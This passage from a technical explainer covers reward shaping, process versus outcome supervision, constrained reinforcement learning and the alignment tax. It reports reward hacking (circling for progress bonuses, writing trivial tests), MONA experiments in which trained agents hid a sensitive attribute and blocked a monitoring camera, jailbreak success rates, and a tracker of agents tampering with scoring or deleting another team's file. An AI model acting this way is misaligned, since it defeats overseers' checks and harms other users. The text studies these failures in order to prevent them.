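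Rerunning the work takes more computation as the run gets longer and the number of messages grows, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The survey found only one method of this kind for individual messages. Calculating Shapley values can take even more computation because it requires averaging over many possible teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley-based credit to train a planning agent and its workers, and reports an average improvement of 14.05 per cent over other multi-agent methods. Its rewards also include the team's overall success and whether each agent's steps ran correctly, so Shapley credit may not account for all of the gain.

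The simple shared reward is sometimes good enough. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe one region of a scan, and another combines their descriptions into a report. The researchers tried calculating each regional agent's credit by removing its text, but concluded this was unnecessary. The calculated credit depended partly on how well the combining agent could compensate for the missing text, so it did not cleanly measure the regional agent's contribution.

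### Substitutes and complements

Supermodular and convex games both rely on complements, whereas greedy choice and market prices work best with substitutes. For example, the printer and cartridge that a greedy buyer failed to buy are worth 10 together and nothing apart. If two people own one item each, that complementarity makes their game convex, and a split of 5 each gives neither a reason to leave.

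The reverse is true of the earlier gross substitutes valuation, in which the three items are worth 5, 4 and 4 separately and 8 together. Greedy choice works there. But if three people each own one item and can earn its separate value alone, they could earn 13 in total by working apart, so no division of 8 will keep them together.

Complements also make it expensive to pay difference rewards in money. In the convex game, total output is 6 and losing any one of the three agents would lower it by 4, so the payments would add up to 12. With diminishing returns, the payments never exceed total output. Overspending isn't a concern when the rewards are only numbers in a training program, because nobody has to fund them.

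Complements make adjustment orderly, but they don't limit how bad the lowest equilibrium can be. Two coding agents may never adopt the new message format, however valuable it is. Diminishing returns do provide a limit under difference rewards. If J is zero when all agents are idle, extra work never lowers J, and each agent's work adds less when others do more, then every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible J. At an equilibrium, no agent could add more by switching to its part in the best plan than it adds now. With diminishing returns, the agents' current contributions add up to at most J at that equilibrium, so adding all the parts of the best plan to the current work could at most double J.

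For example, suppose one robot can clean either the kitchen or the bathroom, each worth 1, and another can clean only the kitchen. If the first robot cleans the kitchen and the second stays idle, neither can raise J by changing its action alone, and J is 1, exactly half the maximum of 2.

Describing actions differently can sometimes turn substitutes into complements. If two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, more output from one usually makes extra output less worthwhile for the other. But if the second firm's action is defined as how much it holds back, the two actions reinforce each other and the game is supermodular. The highest equilibrium is then best for the first firm and worst for the second. This does not generally work with three competing firms, because two of their actions would have to be defined the same way. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity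 in games*, also note that most games can be made to look supermodular by someone who already knows their equilibria, which is of little practical use.

A value function can have both diminishing and increasing returns only if each item or agent always adds the same amount, whatever else is present. Greedy choice, prices and payments for marginal contribution all work in that case, but there is nothing to coordinate. When contributions interact, a designer has to check the condition for each procedure separately. For example, a team may need its agents to be complements so that it stays together, and its tools to be substitutes so that it can choose them one at a time.

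## When do rewards for individual steps leave the best policy unchanged?

Difference rewards divide credit among agents, but developers also have to divide it among the steps of a single agent's work. Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step, while *outcome supervision* gives it feedback only on the finished result. Step rewards show the model where it went wrong, but they may also change which policy gets the most reward.

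### Two roles for step feedback

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared supervision of steps with supervision of outcomes on primary-school word problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But getting sound reasoning as well as right answers required step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to harder problems. When they used reward models to pick one solution from many, the model trained on these judgements picked a correct one for 78 per cent of problems, against 72 per cent for a model trained on final answers.

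Step feedback can divide the reward for the outcome among the steps, or it can apply a separate standard to them. In the theory in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025), the step rewards add up to the outcome reward, so process supervision only gives more detail about the same J. A teacher who marks down a correct answer because the steps were unsound is applying a separate standard. The theorem that follows covers the first role and also shows why the same rewards cannot serve the second.

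### A bonus that pays for circling

Suppose the household robot is in the hall and has to reach the kitchen, which lies beyond the landing. Reaching the kitchen earns 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To encourage progress, the owner adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the robot moves closer to the kitchen. The robot can now earn more by walking back and forth between the hall and the landing forever than by going to the kitchen.

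| Behaviour | Task reward only | With progress bonus | With shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the kitchen | 0.90 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| Back to the hall once, then the kitchen | 0.73 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

The last column uses *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to each step:

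γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here the landing has a potential of 0.5, and the hall and the kitchen have 0. Moving to the landing earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Moving back earns −0.5, which is worth −0.45 after one step of discounting, so a loop earns 0 in total.

The general proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. If the run never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer can remove this term by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. Shaping then changes the value of every policy from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), which preserves the ranking of all policies from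 that start, including the imperfect ones. The old and new rewards are therefore equivalent, which makes them unhackable.

The requirement that terminal states have a potential of 0 is easy to overlook. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, tested the theorem on a task with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. When they gave every state a potential of 1, including the terminal one, the value of the best policy fell from 0.90 to 0.71. With a terminal potential of 0, it would have fallen by 1. The best policy stayed the same in their test, but this was not guaranteed, because a nonzero terminal potential adds a term to the return that depends on how long the run lasts.

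For example, an agent can finish a job worth 1 in one step or a job worth 2 in two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second job is worth 1.8. If every state has a potential of 10, including the terminal ones, each step adds a reward of −1. The short job is then worth 0 and the long one −0.1, so the agent wrongly picks the short job. If terminal states have a potential of 0 instead, the short job is worth −9 and the long one −8.2, so the long job is better by 0.8, as it was without the added rewards.

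Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that if a step reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some task reward for which no policy that is best with the step reward is best without it. To see why, consider the case without discounting. If the agent always earned the same total step reward on every route between two states, the designer could define each state's potential as the total earned on the way there, and the reward would have the potential-based form. So if the reward lacks this form, the agent must earn different totals on two routes between the same states. Suppose the agent's only choice in a task is between these routes, and the route with the smaller step rewards is slightly better for the task. The step rewards outweigh this advantage, and the agent takes the worse route.

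The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in some tasks. A progress bonus of 0.1 would be harmless for the robot, because circling would earn 0.53 and going straight to the kitchen would earn 1.09. But the owner must know the task reward and the layout of the house to be sure of this. Potential-based shaping works without that knowledge, so its agreement with J is structural.

### Shaping cannot make a procedure matter

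If two plans start in the same state and have the same value under the task reward, they also have the same value after shaping, however different their steps are. Shaping therefore can't be used to choose between them on the basis of procedure.

In the earlier choice, W was a deceptive plan worth 10 and X was an honest plan worth 9. Suppose there is no discounting and the designer tries to favour honesty by giving a potential of 5 to every state in which the agent has not yet lied. Lying then reduces the agent's reward by 5. The honest agent also loses 5 when it finishes, because the terminal state has a potential of 0. The totals are 5 for W and 4 for X, so the agent still lies.

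If the designer let the honest agent keep its 5 at the end, X would score higher, 9 to 5. But this would no longer be shaping, because it changes the objective in the same way as subtracting 5 from every deceptive plan. Shaping can influence which policies an agent tries first, and so perhaps which one it ends up with if training stops early, but it cannot make honesty the best policy where lying has the higher J.

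### Scoring a step by what follows it

To avoid paying for step labels, developers often estimate them from outcomes. They stop a solution after a given step, have a model complete it many times, and count how often the answer is right. This frequency estimates a *Q-function*, which is the expected total reward from taking an action in a given state and then following a reference policy μ. The *advantage* of the action is its Q-value minus the expected total reward from following μ from that same state.

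Jia and colleagues prove that step rewards equal to the advantages of any reference policy μ, even a very bad one, have the same best policies as the original task. This holds because an advantage is the task reward plus a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. The shaping term's potential at each state is the value of following μ from there. The step rewards therefore change the value of every policy π from J(π) to J(π) − J(μ), and J(μ) is the same for every π.

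Q-values lack the subtraction that makes the potentials cancel. In an example from the paper, an agent first goes left or right for no reward, then takes one more action. The best second action earns 1 on the left and ⅔ on the right. The reference policy goes left and always chooses the worse second action, which earns 0 on the left and ½ on the right.

| | True reward | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
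| Go left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best second action on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Best second action on the right | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅙ |
| Total on the right | ⅔ | 1⅙ | ⅔ |

An agent that maximises the sum of the Q-values goes right and loses ⅓. The Q-value for going right already includes the ½ that the reference policy would earn next, and the agent then also collects the reward for the second action. The advantages avoid this double counting, and their totals equal the true totals because J(μ) is 0.

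The result for advantages assumes that the agent maximises the total over all its steps. An agent that took the action with the highest advantage at each step would go right, since ½ is more than 0. That ½ depends on the reference policy playing poorly on the left.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Some training methods deliberately make agents short-sighted. In *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, Farquhar and colleagues train an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Later rewards do not count towards the action, so the agent has no incentive to work towards a future gain that the overseer would not approve of.

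Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes a program, earning a reward of 1 if the program passes them. The program passes thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial tests every time, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, which have an expected reward of 1 rather than 0.6. Adding the overseer's approval to the reward may not change this. If the approval is 0.6 for thorough tests and 0.3 for trivial ones, the totals are 1.2 and 1.3, so trivial tests still earn more. Under MONA, the agent chooses which tests to write based only on the approval, so it writes thorough ones.

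One of the three experiments in *MONA* used a task of this kind. In another, a language model reviewed loan applications in two stages and could hide a sensitive characteristic in what it passed from the first stage to the second. In the third, an agent in a grid world could block the camera monitoring it and then collect extra reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the unwanted strategy in all three settings, and MONA prevented it. This is evidence that the incentive works as intended in small environments, where the researchers knew which strategy to look for.

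Unlike shaping, MONA changes the best policy, which can reduce outcome value. The agent cannot learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't recognize the value of its first steps. In the example with left and right, an overseer who expected the reference policy to take over would approve of going right, and the loss in outcome value would be ⅓. An overseer who foresaw the best second action would score left at 1 and right at ⅔, and no value would be lost. The right score for a myopic agent is therefore a Q-value based on the best continuation.

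MONA also has no effect on a cheat that the agent can complete in a single step. The approval has to come from the overseer's own forecast. If developers kept adjusting the approval to match the rewards that agents later earned, agents would gradually get approval for trivial tests, and the long-term incentive would return.

### What final results reveal about single steps

Jia and colleagues show that when step and outcome rewards describe the same J, a model needs only modestly more data to learn from outcome rewards, under a condition on how well the data cover the new policy. They measure coverage by comparing the probability that the new policy takes each action in each state with the probability that the policy that produced the data took it. C is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second.

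Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the state records only the step number. If the data come from random choices, a policy that always takes the first action has a C of 2, since it takes that action twice as often as it appears in the data. The policy's complete run has a probability of about one in a million in the data, so the same ratio for complete runs is about a million. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback depended on the ratio for complete runs, which made outcome feedback look impractical for long tasks.

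Jia and colleagues' method finds step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, and then uses them as if somebody had measured them. With n runs of H steps, the error in any policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/n),

apart from a factor for the number of reward functions under consideration. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to C and, at worst, to the cube of the number of steps.

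The estimated rewards for individual steps can be wrong even when their sum over each run is right, for example if they are 1 too high early on and 1 too low later. These errors might no longer cancel if a new policy combined the early part of one run with the late part of another. But if many different histories lead to the same state, the data already contain such combinations, so the sums can be right for all of them only if the total error up to that state is about the same for every history. Errors that cancel completely in this way are a shaping term, so they leave the best policy unchanged. Because these errors don't change the totals, you cannot tell from the totals alone which step earned the reward.

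The condition is much harder to meet for language models. The state is usually defined as the whole text so far, so only one history leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage ratio then becomes essentially the ratio for complete runs.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a lower bound for settings in which the evidence about early steps fades. Imagine two sets of runs that differ only in whether a particular step was sound. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between them, for instance because a model can recover from an error or make a new one after a sound step. If the difference is Δ² at first and k steps remain, telling the two sets apart from final results takes at least

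n = (1 − ε)² / (ηᵏΔ²)

runs, where ε is the acceptable sum of the two error probabilities. With η at 0.9, Δ² at 0.1 and a million runs, this rules out reliable judgements about steps more than about 110 steps from the end. With η at 0.7 the limit is about 32 steps. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps in the first case and two in the second.

Emadi notes that this does not contradict the result of Jia and colleagues, because the coverage ratio in this setting grows exponentially with the length of the task. The bound also concerns whether one step was sound, not which policy is best. In the example with a million runs, a step beyond the limit changes the probability of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. Misjudging one such step hardly affects J, although misjudging many could. But even one such error matters a great deal to a developer who wants each step to be honest or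 valid for its own sake, and final results provide almost no information about whether a step is.

Sampling more continuations from the same point reduces noise, but the difference to detect is still tiny for early steps. Extra samples may also help less if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations reduce noise only as much as five independent ones would. This limit does not apply when a model continues the same text with fresh random choices each time, because the results are then independent given that text.

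Checkpoints help more because they shorten the distance to the next piece of evidence. Emadi proves that if information fades at a constant rate, spacing checkpoints evenly is best for the step that is hardest to judge. With three evenly spaced checkpoints in a 100-step task, no step is more than 25 steps from the next checkpoint or the end of the task.

Developers who obtain step labels still have to decide how to combine them. When a single error ruins the result, the number of correct steps can be a poor measure of success. A model that gets each of 100 steps right independently with a probability of 99 per cent averages 99 correct steps, but gets all 100 right only 37 per cent of the time. Adding up the correct steps can even favour the worse policy. Suppose one policy always makes exactly one error in 100 steps, while another makes none half the time and 50 the other half. The first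 averages 99 correct steps but never succeeds, whereas the second averages 75 and succeeds half the time. A penalty of 1 for the first error, with nothing for later ones, would rank the two policies correctly, because the total is 0 for a valid solution and −1 for any other.

### Learning to check steps without step labels

A model may learn more about steps from final results if it judges solutions instead of producing them. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had language models read a solution, reason about it, label each step as valid or invalid, and then judge whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended only on this last judgment. After training on 3,200 solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical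 solution. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions.

Their explanation is a bound on how much the model's written reasoning must reveal about which steps are valid:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

U is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons, in bits. E is the uncertainty corresponding to its error rate after reasoning, and L is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if one knew which steps were valid, both also in bits. Suppose the model initially considers two outcomes equally likely (U = 1), its verdicts after reasoning are wrong 10 per cent of the time (E = 0.47), and L = 0.1. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If L were 0.6, the bound would be negative, and the reasoning might contain no information about the steps.

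The bound implies that the method can fail if the model can guess the outcome without reasoning, if training does not improve its verdicts, or if valid steps do not settle the outcome. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may be unable to express what it knows step by step. They observed several such failures:

- When the model had to give labels without writing out its reasoning, its ProcessBench score rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with reasoning.
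- On tasks for AI agents, where a run may fail because of something the agent never did, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. One model got worse on one of the four benchmarks.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined.

The last case shows a weakness in the bound. Reasoning that reveals only that an error exists somewhere already contains information about the steps, and it can support a correct verdict without identifying the faulty step. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdicts no longer improve and responses start to get shorter, a rule that needs no step labels.

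Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that outcome training favours shortcuts in general and that step checks exclude them. But they come close to assuming this conclusion, because their premises are that the shortcut fully predicts the training reward, is much easier to learn than real reasoning, and cannot produce steps that pass the checks.

### Shaping in language-model training

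Several methods from 2026 use differences in a score as step rewards, but they meet the conditions of the shaping theorem to different degrees. Hounwanou and colleagues come closest, using a language model's rating of an agent's progress in each state as the potential. Misleading ratings can slow learning but cannot change which policies are best.

Their algorithm still has a gap when the agent switches subgoals. It adds the state's rating under the old subgoal when the agent arrives and subtracts its rating under the new subgoal when the agent leaves, so the two ratings may not cancel. If the state is rated 1 under the completed subgoal and 0 under the next, the agent keeps a gain of 1. An agent that could get the planner to reissue completed subgoals might collect this gain repeatedly. Using the new subgoal's rating for both steps would close the gap.

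A similar problem arises if developers revise the ratings during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas the guidance in current systems often changes as they learn. If a state's rating rises after the agent arrives but before it leaves, the amount added on arrival and the amount subtracted on departure again don't cancel.

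In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They score the model's provisional answer before and after it uses the tool, giving 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and reward the change in score. When they rewarded the sum of the two scores instead, the model's reward rose quickly at first because it could raise both scores by writing an answer early, but the model ended up below one trained on final answers alone. On five benchmarks, the full method averaged 72.0 per cent and the version that rewarded the sum averaged 67.5 per cent.

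This is another form of the robot's loop, and taking the difference is a good remedy. But the theorem does not cover this method, because the first provisional answer depends on the model's earlier reasoning, whereas the theorem's starting potential is the same for every policy. A model that reasons to a wrong answer and then corrects it with the tool earns 2, while a model that was right all along earns 0. Full shaping would also penalize the first model for reaching the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues limit the incentive to reach a wrong answer first by giving the difference a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer.

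The resemblance is looser still in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026). Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Every step of a successful proof gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each step before the first error gets −0.05, and each step from the error onwards gets −0.1. Kim and Yun show that the rewards in any one proof attempt can be written as differences in a potential, but they do not claim that this guarantees the best policy stays the same. Any list of numbers can be written this way. The theorem requires one potential for all attempts, but here the same opening steps get 1 each if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 each if it later fails.

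Their training also credits each step with its own step reward and ignores later ones, so the step rewards can't cancel out over time. This part of the method is closer to MONA, although the training still credits every step with the reward for the whole proof. With 64 attempts per problem on the MiniF2F benchmark, the original method proved 59.2 per cent of the theorems. A version that added up the later step rewards, as the theorem assumes, proved 57.5 per cent, and training on outcomes alone gave 57.9 per cent.

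One failed attempt shows the difference between a valid step and a useful one. A problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for every function that satisfies a given equation. The model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and then called an automatic procedure that could not handle the problem. Lean accepted every step before that call, so only the call received the larger penalty. If the potential had been the probability of completing the proof, the valid substitutions would have received no reward unless they made a proof more likely.

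## What does a hard constraint on an AI system cost, and when is it free?

Potential-based step rewards cannot make honesty the best policy when lying earns a higher outcome reward. A developer can instead impose a *hard constraint*, which forbids lying or limits how often the agent may do something, and train the agent to do as well as it can within that constraint. The constraint's price of procedure depends on what else the agent can do.

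Suppose a delivery robot can reach an address in 4 minutes through a private garden, 7 minutes by road or 12 minutes by footpath. The robot's objective, J, is 20 minus the minutes taken, so the routes score 16, 13 and 8. If the garden's owner forbids the robot to cross it, the robot takes the road, which reduces J by 3, the difference between the best route and the best permitted one. The footpath affects this loss only if roadworks close the road, in which case the ban lowers J by 8. If the city opens a cycle path that also takes 4 minutes, the ban does not lower J.

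### Shadow prices

Many constraints limit an amount. Suppose a company limits how many hours a day a coding agent can work unsupervised, and x unsupervised hours are worth 12x − x². Without a limit, the value would be highest at 6 hours. The *shadow price* of the limit is the rate at which the best achievable value rises as the limit loosens.

| Limit (hours) | Hours used | Value | Loss from the limit | Shadow price per hour |
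|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The limit of 3 hours is *binding*, because the agent uses all of it and would gain from more. The shadow price is 6 per hour, so another six minutes would add about 0.6. This rate holds only for small changes. Multiplying it by the three missing hours gives 18, twice the actual loss, because each further hour adds less than the one before.

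With a limit of 8 hours, the agent leaves 2 hours unused, and a slightly looser or tighter limit would make no difference. This is an example of *complementary slackness*, the rule that an allowance has a shadow price of zero if the best policy leaves part of it unused.

A constraint with a zero shadow price can still cause a loss. If the owner lets the robot go one metre into the garden, the robot gains nothing, because it still cannot get across. The shadow price of another metre is therefore zero, but removing the whole rule would gain 3. In the coding example, a zero shadow price does mean zero loss, because the value curve has only one peak, so there is no higher one beyond the limit.

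### Limits on averages

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds limits of this kind to reinforcement learning. The agent maximises J while keeping the expected total of another quantity, such as trips through the garden, within a limit.

These problems are easier than they look because J and the other score are linear in the policy's visit counts, and the set of achievable visit counts is convex. The set is convex because an agent can get the average of two policies' counts by tossing a coin at the start to choose between them. A single policy can reproduce this average by choosing each action in proportion to its averaged count in that state.

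For example, suppose a robot in a hall can wait there or leave for good, and the discount factor is 0.75. If it always waits, its visit count for waiting is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, or 4. If it leaves at once, its count for leaving is 1. Choosing between these two policies by a fair coin toss at the start gives expected counts of 2 for waiting and 0.5 for leaving. A robot that waits with probability 0.8 at every step has the same counts. Waiting with probability 0.5 at every step would give different counts, because the policy that always waits spends more time in the hall and so gets more weight there.

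With finitely many states and actions, the designer's problem is therefore a standard linear programme: maximise a linear function over a convex set with flat sides. Every such problem has a second form, called the *dual*, in which a penalty replaces the limit. Suppose the delivery robot may cross the garden on at most 20 per cent of trips. Its best policy crosses on exactly 20 per cent, for an average value of 13.6. In the dual, the robot may use the garden on any share of trips, but if that share exceeds 0.2, it incurs a penalty equal to the excess times some weight. If the share is below 0.2, it receives a bonus at the same rate.

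| Penalty weight | Best share of garden trips | Value after penalty | Value of the deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 14.4 | 16 |
| 3 | Any | 13.6 | 13 to 16 |
| 4 | 0% | 13.8 | 13 |

The lowest figure in the third column is 13.6, the same as the best value under the limit. The difference between the two, called the *duality gap*, is therefore zero. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap whenever rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit.

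The robot would earn 16 without the limit, and the limit reduces this by 2.4 whether the designer imposes it directly or finds the right penalty. The right penalty also doesn't ensure that the robot keeps to the limit. With a penalty weight of 3, the robot scores the same after the penalty for any share of garden trips, including 100 per cent. A training program that raises the weight after too many garden trips and lowers it after too few can make the robot switch between always and never using the garden, so that only the average over training meets the limit.

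The result also depends on the robot being able to choose its route at random. If it has to follow the same route every time, the best it can do within the limit is 13, but the lowest value after penalty is still 13.6, a gap of 0.6.

### Rules about single acts and logical norms

A limit on an average allows individual violations. For example, a robot that may cross the garden on up to 20 per cent of trips can trample the flowers on one of those trips without breaking the limit. To forbid an act completely, a designer can remove it from the available actions, provided the state contains enough information to recognise the act.

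Many norms concern the order of events or the relation between several acts. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home care robot that reminds a person to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. The fastest order for these tasks may conflict with the expectation that breakfast usually follows the shower and medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. They write such norms in a logic of obligation that can express statements such as "with probability at least 0.5, the agent eventually reaches the ...".

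Policies that satisfy a logical norm need not form a convex set, and when they don't, linear programming no longer applies. Suppose a household wants a predictable routine, with showers before breakfast on at least 90 per cent of days or after breakfast on at least 90 per cent. Always showering before breakfast satisfies the norm, and so does always showering after it, but tossing a coin each morning to choose between them does not.

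Makarova and Abbas instead improve a policy step by step, accepting only changes that keep it within the norm. They prove that this reaches a local optimum, which may be worse than the best compliant policy. If a robot trained this way scores 5 points lower than an unconstrained one, some of that gap may come from the search method, and a better search could recover it without relaxing the norm.

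### When safe behaviour is also informative

So far we have assumed that the designer knows which actions are safe. An agent that does not know this may have to forgo harmless actions. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) compares a controller that must be safe under every plausible model of its environment with one that knows the true model and must be safe only under that model. The difference in value between the two is the loss from having to stay safe while uncertain.

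In one example, a controller sends a device a command between 0 and 1 in each round and earns a reward equal to the command. The device may be healthy or worn. A worn device overheats once the sum of its squared commands exceeds a fixed budget, whereas a healthy one never overheats. A noisy sensor helps tell them apart, but only when the commands are large enough to use up the budget.

Suppose the budget is 2, the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 1,000 rounds. The controller may overheat a worn device with probability at most one in a million. To exceed the budget with that confidence, it needs roughly 14 nats of evidence (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but it can collect at most 1 nat while within the budget. Spreading smaller commands over more rounds provides no more evidence in total. A controller that knows the device is healthy earns 1,000, and one that stays within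 the budget earns at most about 45. By Saligrama's bound, every controller that meets the safety requirement loses at least about 176 on a healthy device, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A car with uncertain brakes does not have this problem. On each trip, the car approaches a wall and receives more reward the faster it enters the last stretch. The controller picks the highest speed from which the car could stop, given a cautious estimate of its brakes, and then brakes as hard as possible. If the stretch is 50 metres long and the brakes can slow the car by at least 4 metres per second squared, 20 metres per second is safe. Each hard stop also provides a measurement of the brakes. If the true figure is 8, the cautious estimate gradually rises towards it, and the permitted speed towards 28 metres per second.

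The manoeuvre that keeps the car safe also supplies the information, so the controller needs no separate period of exploration. Saligrama calls this property *alignment* and proves that when it holds, the total loss over T trips grows at most in proportion to √(T log T), so the average loss per trip shrinks towards zero. The proof requires that the brakes do not change and that the car can return to the same starting point after each trip.

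Some cases fall in between. Suppose one of eight components is faulty and the controller has to divide its output among all the suspects. It achieves an eighth of full output when it cannot rule any out and half when it has narrowed them down to two. Relaxing the safety requirement can also help. Saligrama cites work on a related problem in which permitting a limited number of violations allowed the exploration that a strict requirement ruled out.

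### The alignment tax

The usual measure of how much performance a language model loses to safety training is the *alignment tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on general tasks before safety training minus its score afterwards. Unlike the price of procedure, the tax compares two particular models, so it includes any loss that a better training method would have avoided.

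Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to such damage. A training step that makes a model safer may also change parameters it needs for other tasks. Developers have tried to prevent this by mixing general data into safety training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022, or by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The new method uses small samples of general tasks to estimate which directions of change would affect performance on them, then removes the part of each safety step that lies in those directions. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, only the first affects general tasks, and the best step for safety is (3, 4). The method takes the step (0, 4) instead. To a first approximation, this leaves general performance unchanged and makes 64 per cent as much progress on safety (16 instead of 25, the squared lengths of the steps). If the best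 step for safety had been (0, 5), the method would have removed nothing, and the constraint would not have reduced progress on safety.

Sun and colleagues tested this method on two models that had supervised training on examples and then training on preferences. The average improvement across their tests rose from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine safety and general tests, so they show a better overall trade-off but not how much of the tax the method removed. The method could also sacrifice some general performance, since it removes the overlapping part of a step even when that part would have helped.

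Sun and colleagues do not claim that interference explains the whole tax. A model may also get worse because of poor training data, an objective that does not match what the developers want, or a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Some of the apparent loss may come from the benchmark.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of measurement problems, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters when performance losses are small. If a model answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 1.8 percentage points. A drop of 2 points after safety training could easily be chance, unless the researchers compare the two models question by question. A benchmark can also miss a real loss. Another study in the survey found that the leading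 models' scores on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were too close together for small differences to mean much.

Safety scores can also mislead. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, depends on how many attempts the tester allows. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who reports only the 2 per cent figure may overstate how much safety the model gained in return for its lost performance.

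Training for better results can also make a model less truthful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies in which models trained to reason at length made up facts more often than other models and were worse at declining questions that had no answer. Those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their findings may not hold for current models.

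### How often agents break the rules

A written constraint restricts an agent only if the agent follows it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

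| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 per cent. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between the GPT and Claude models, but not for the difference between those models and the last two.

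These rates do not show how much worse a model performs because it follows the rules. A model may cheat rarely because it accepts worse results, or because it is good enough to succeed honestly. To tell which, we would need to know how well each model did when it did not cheat.

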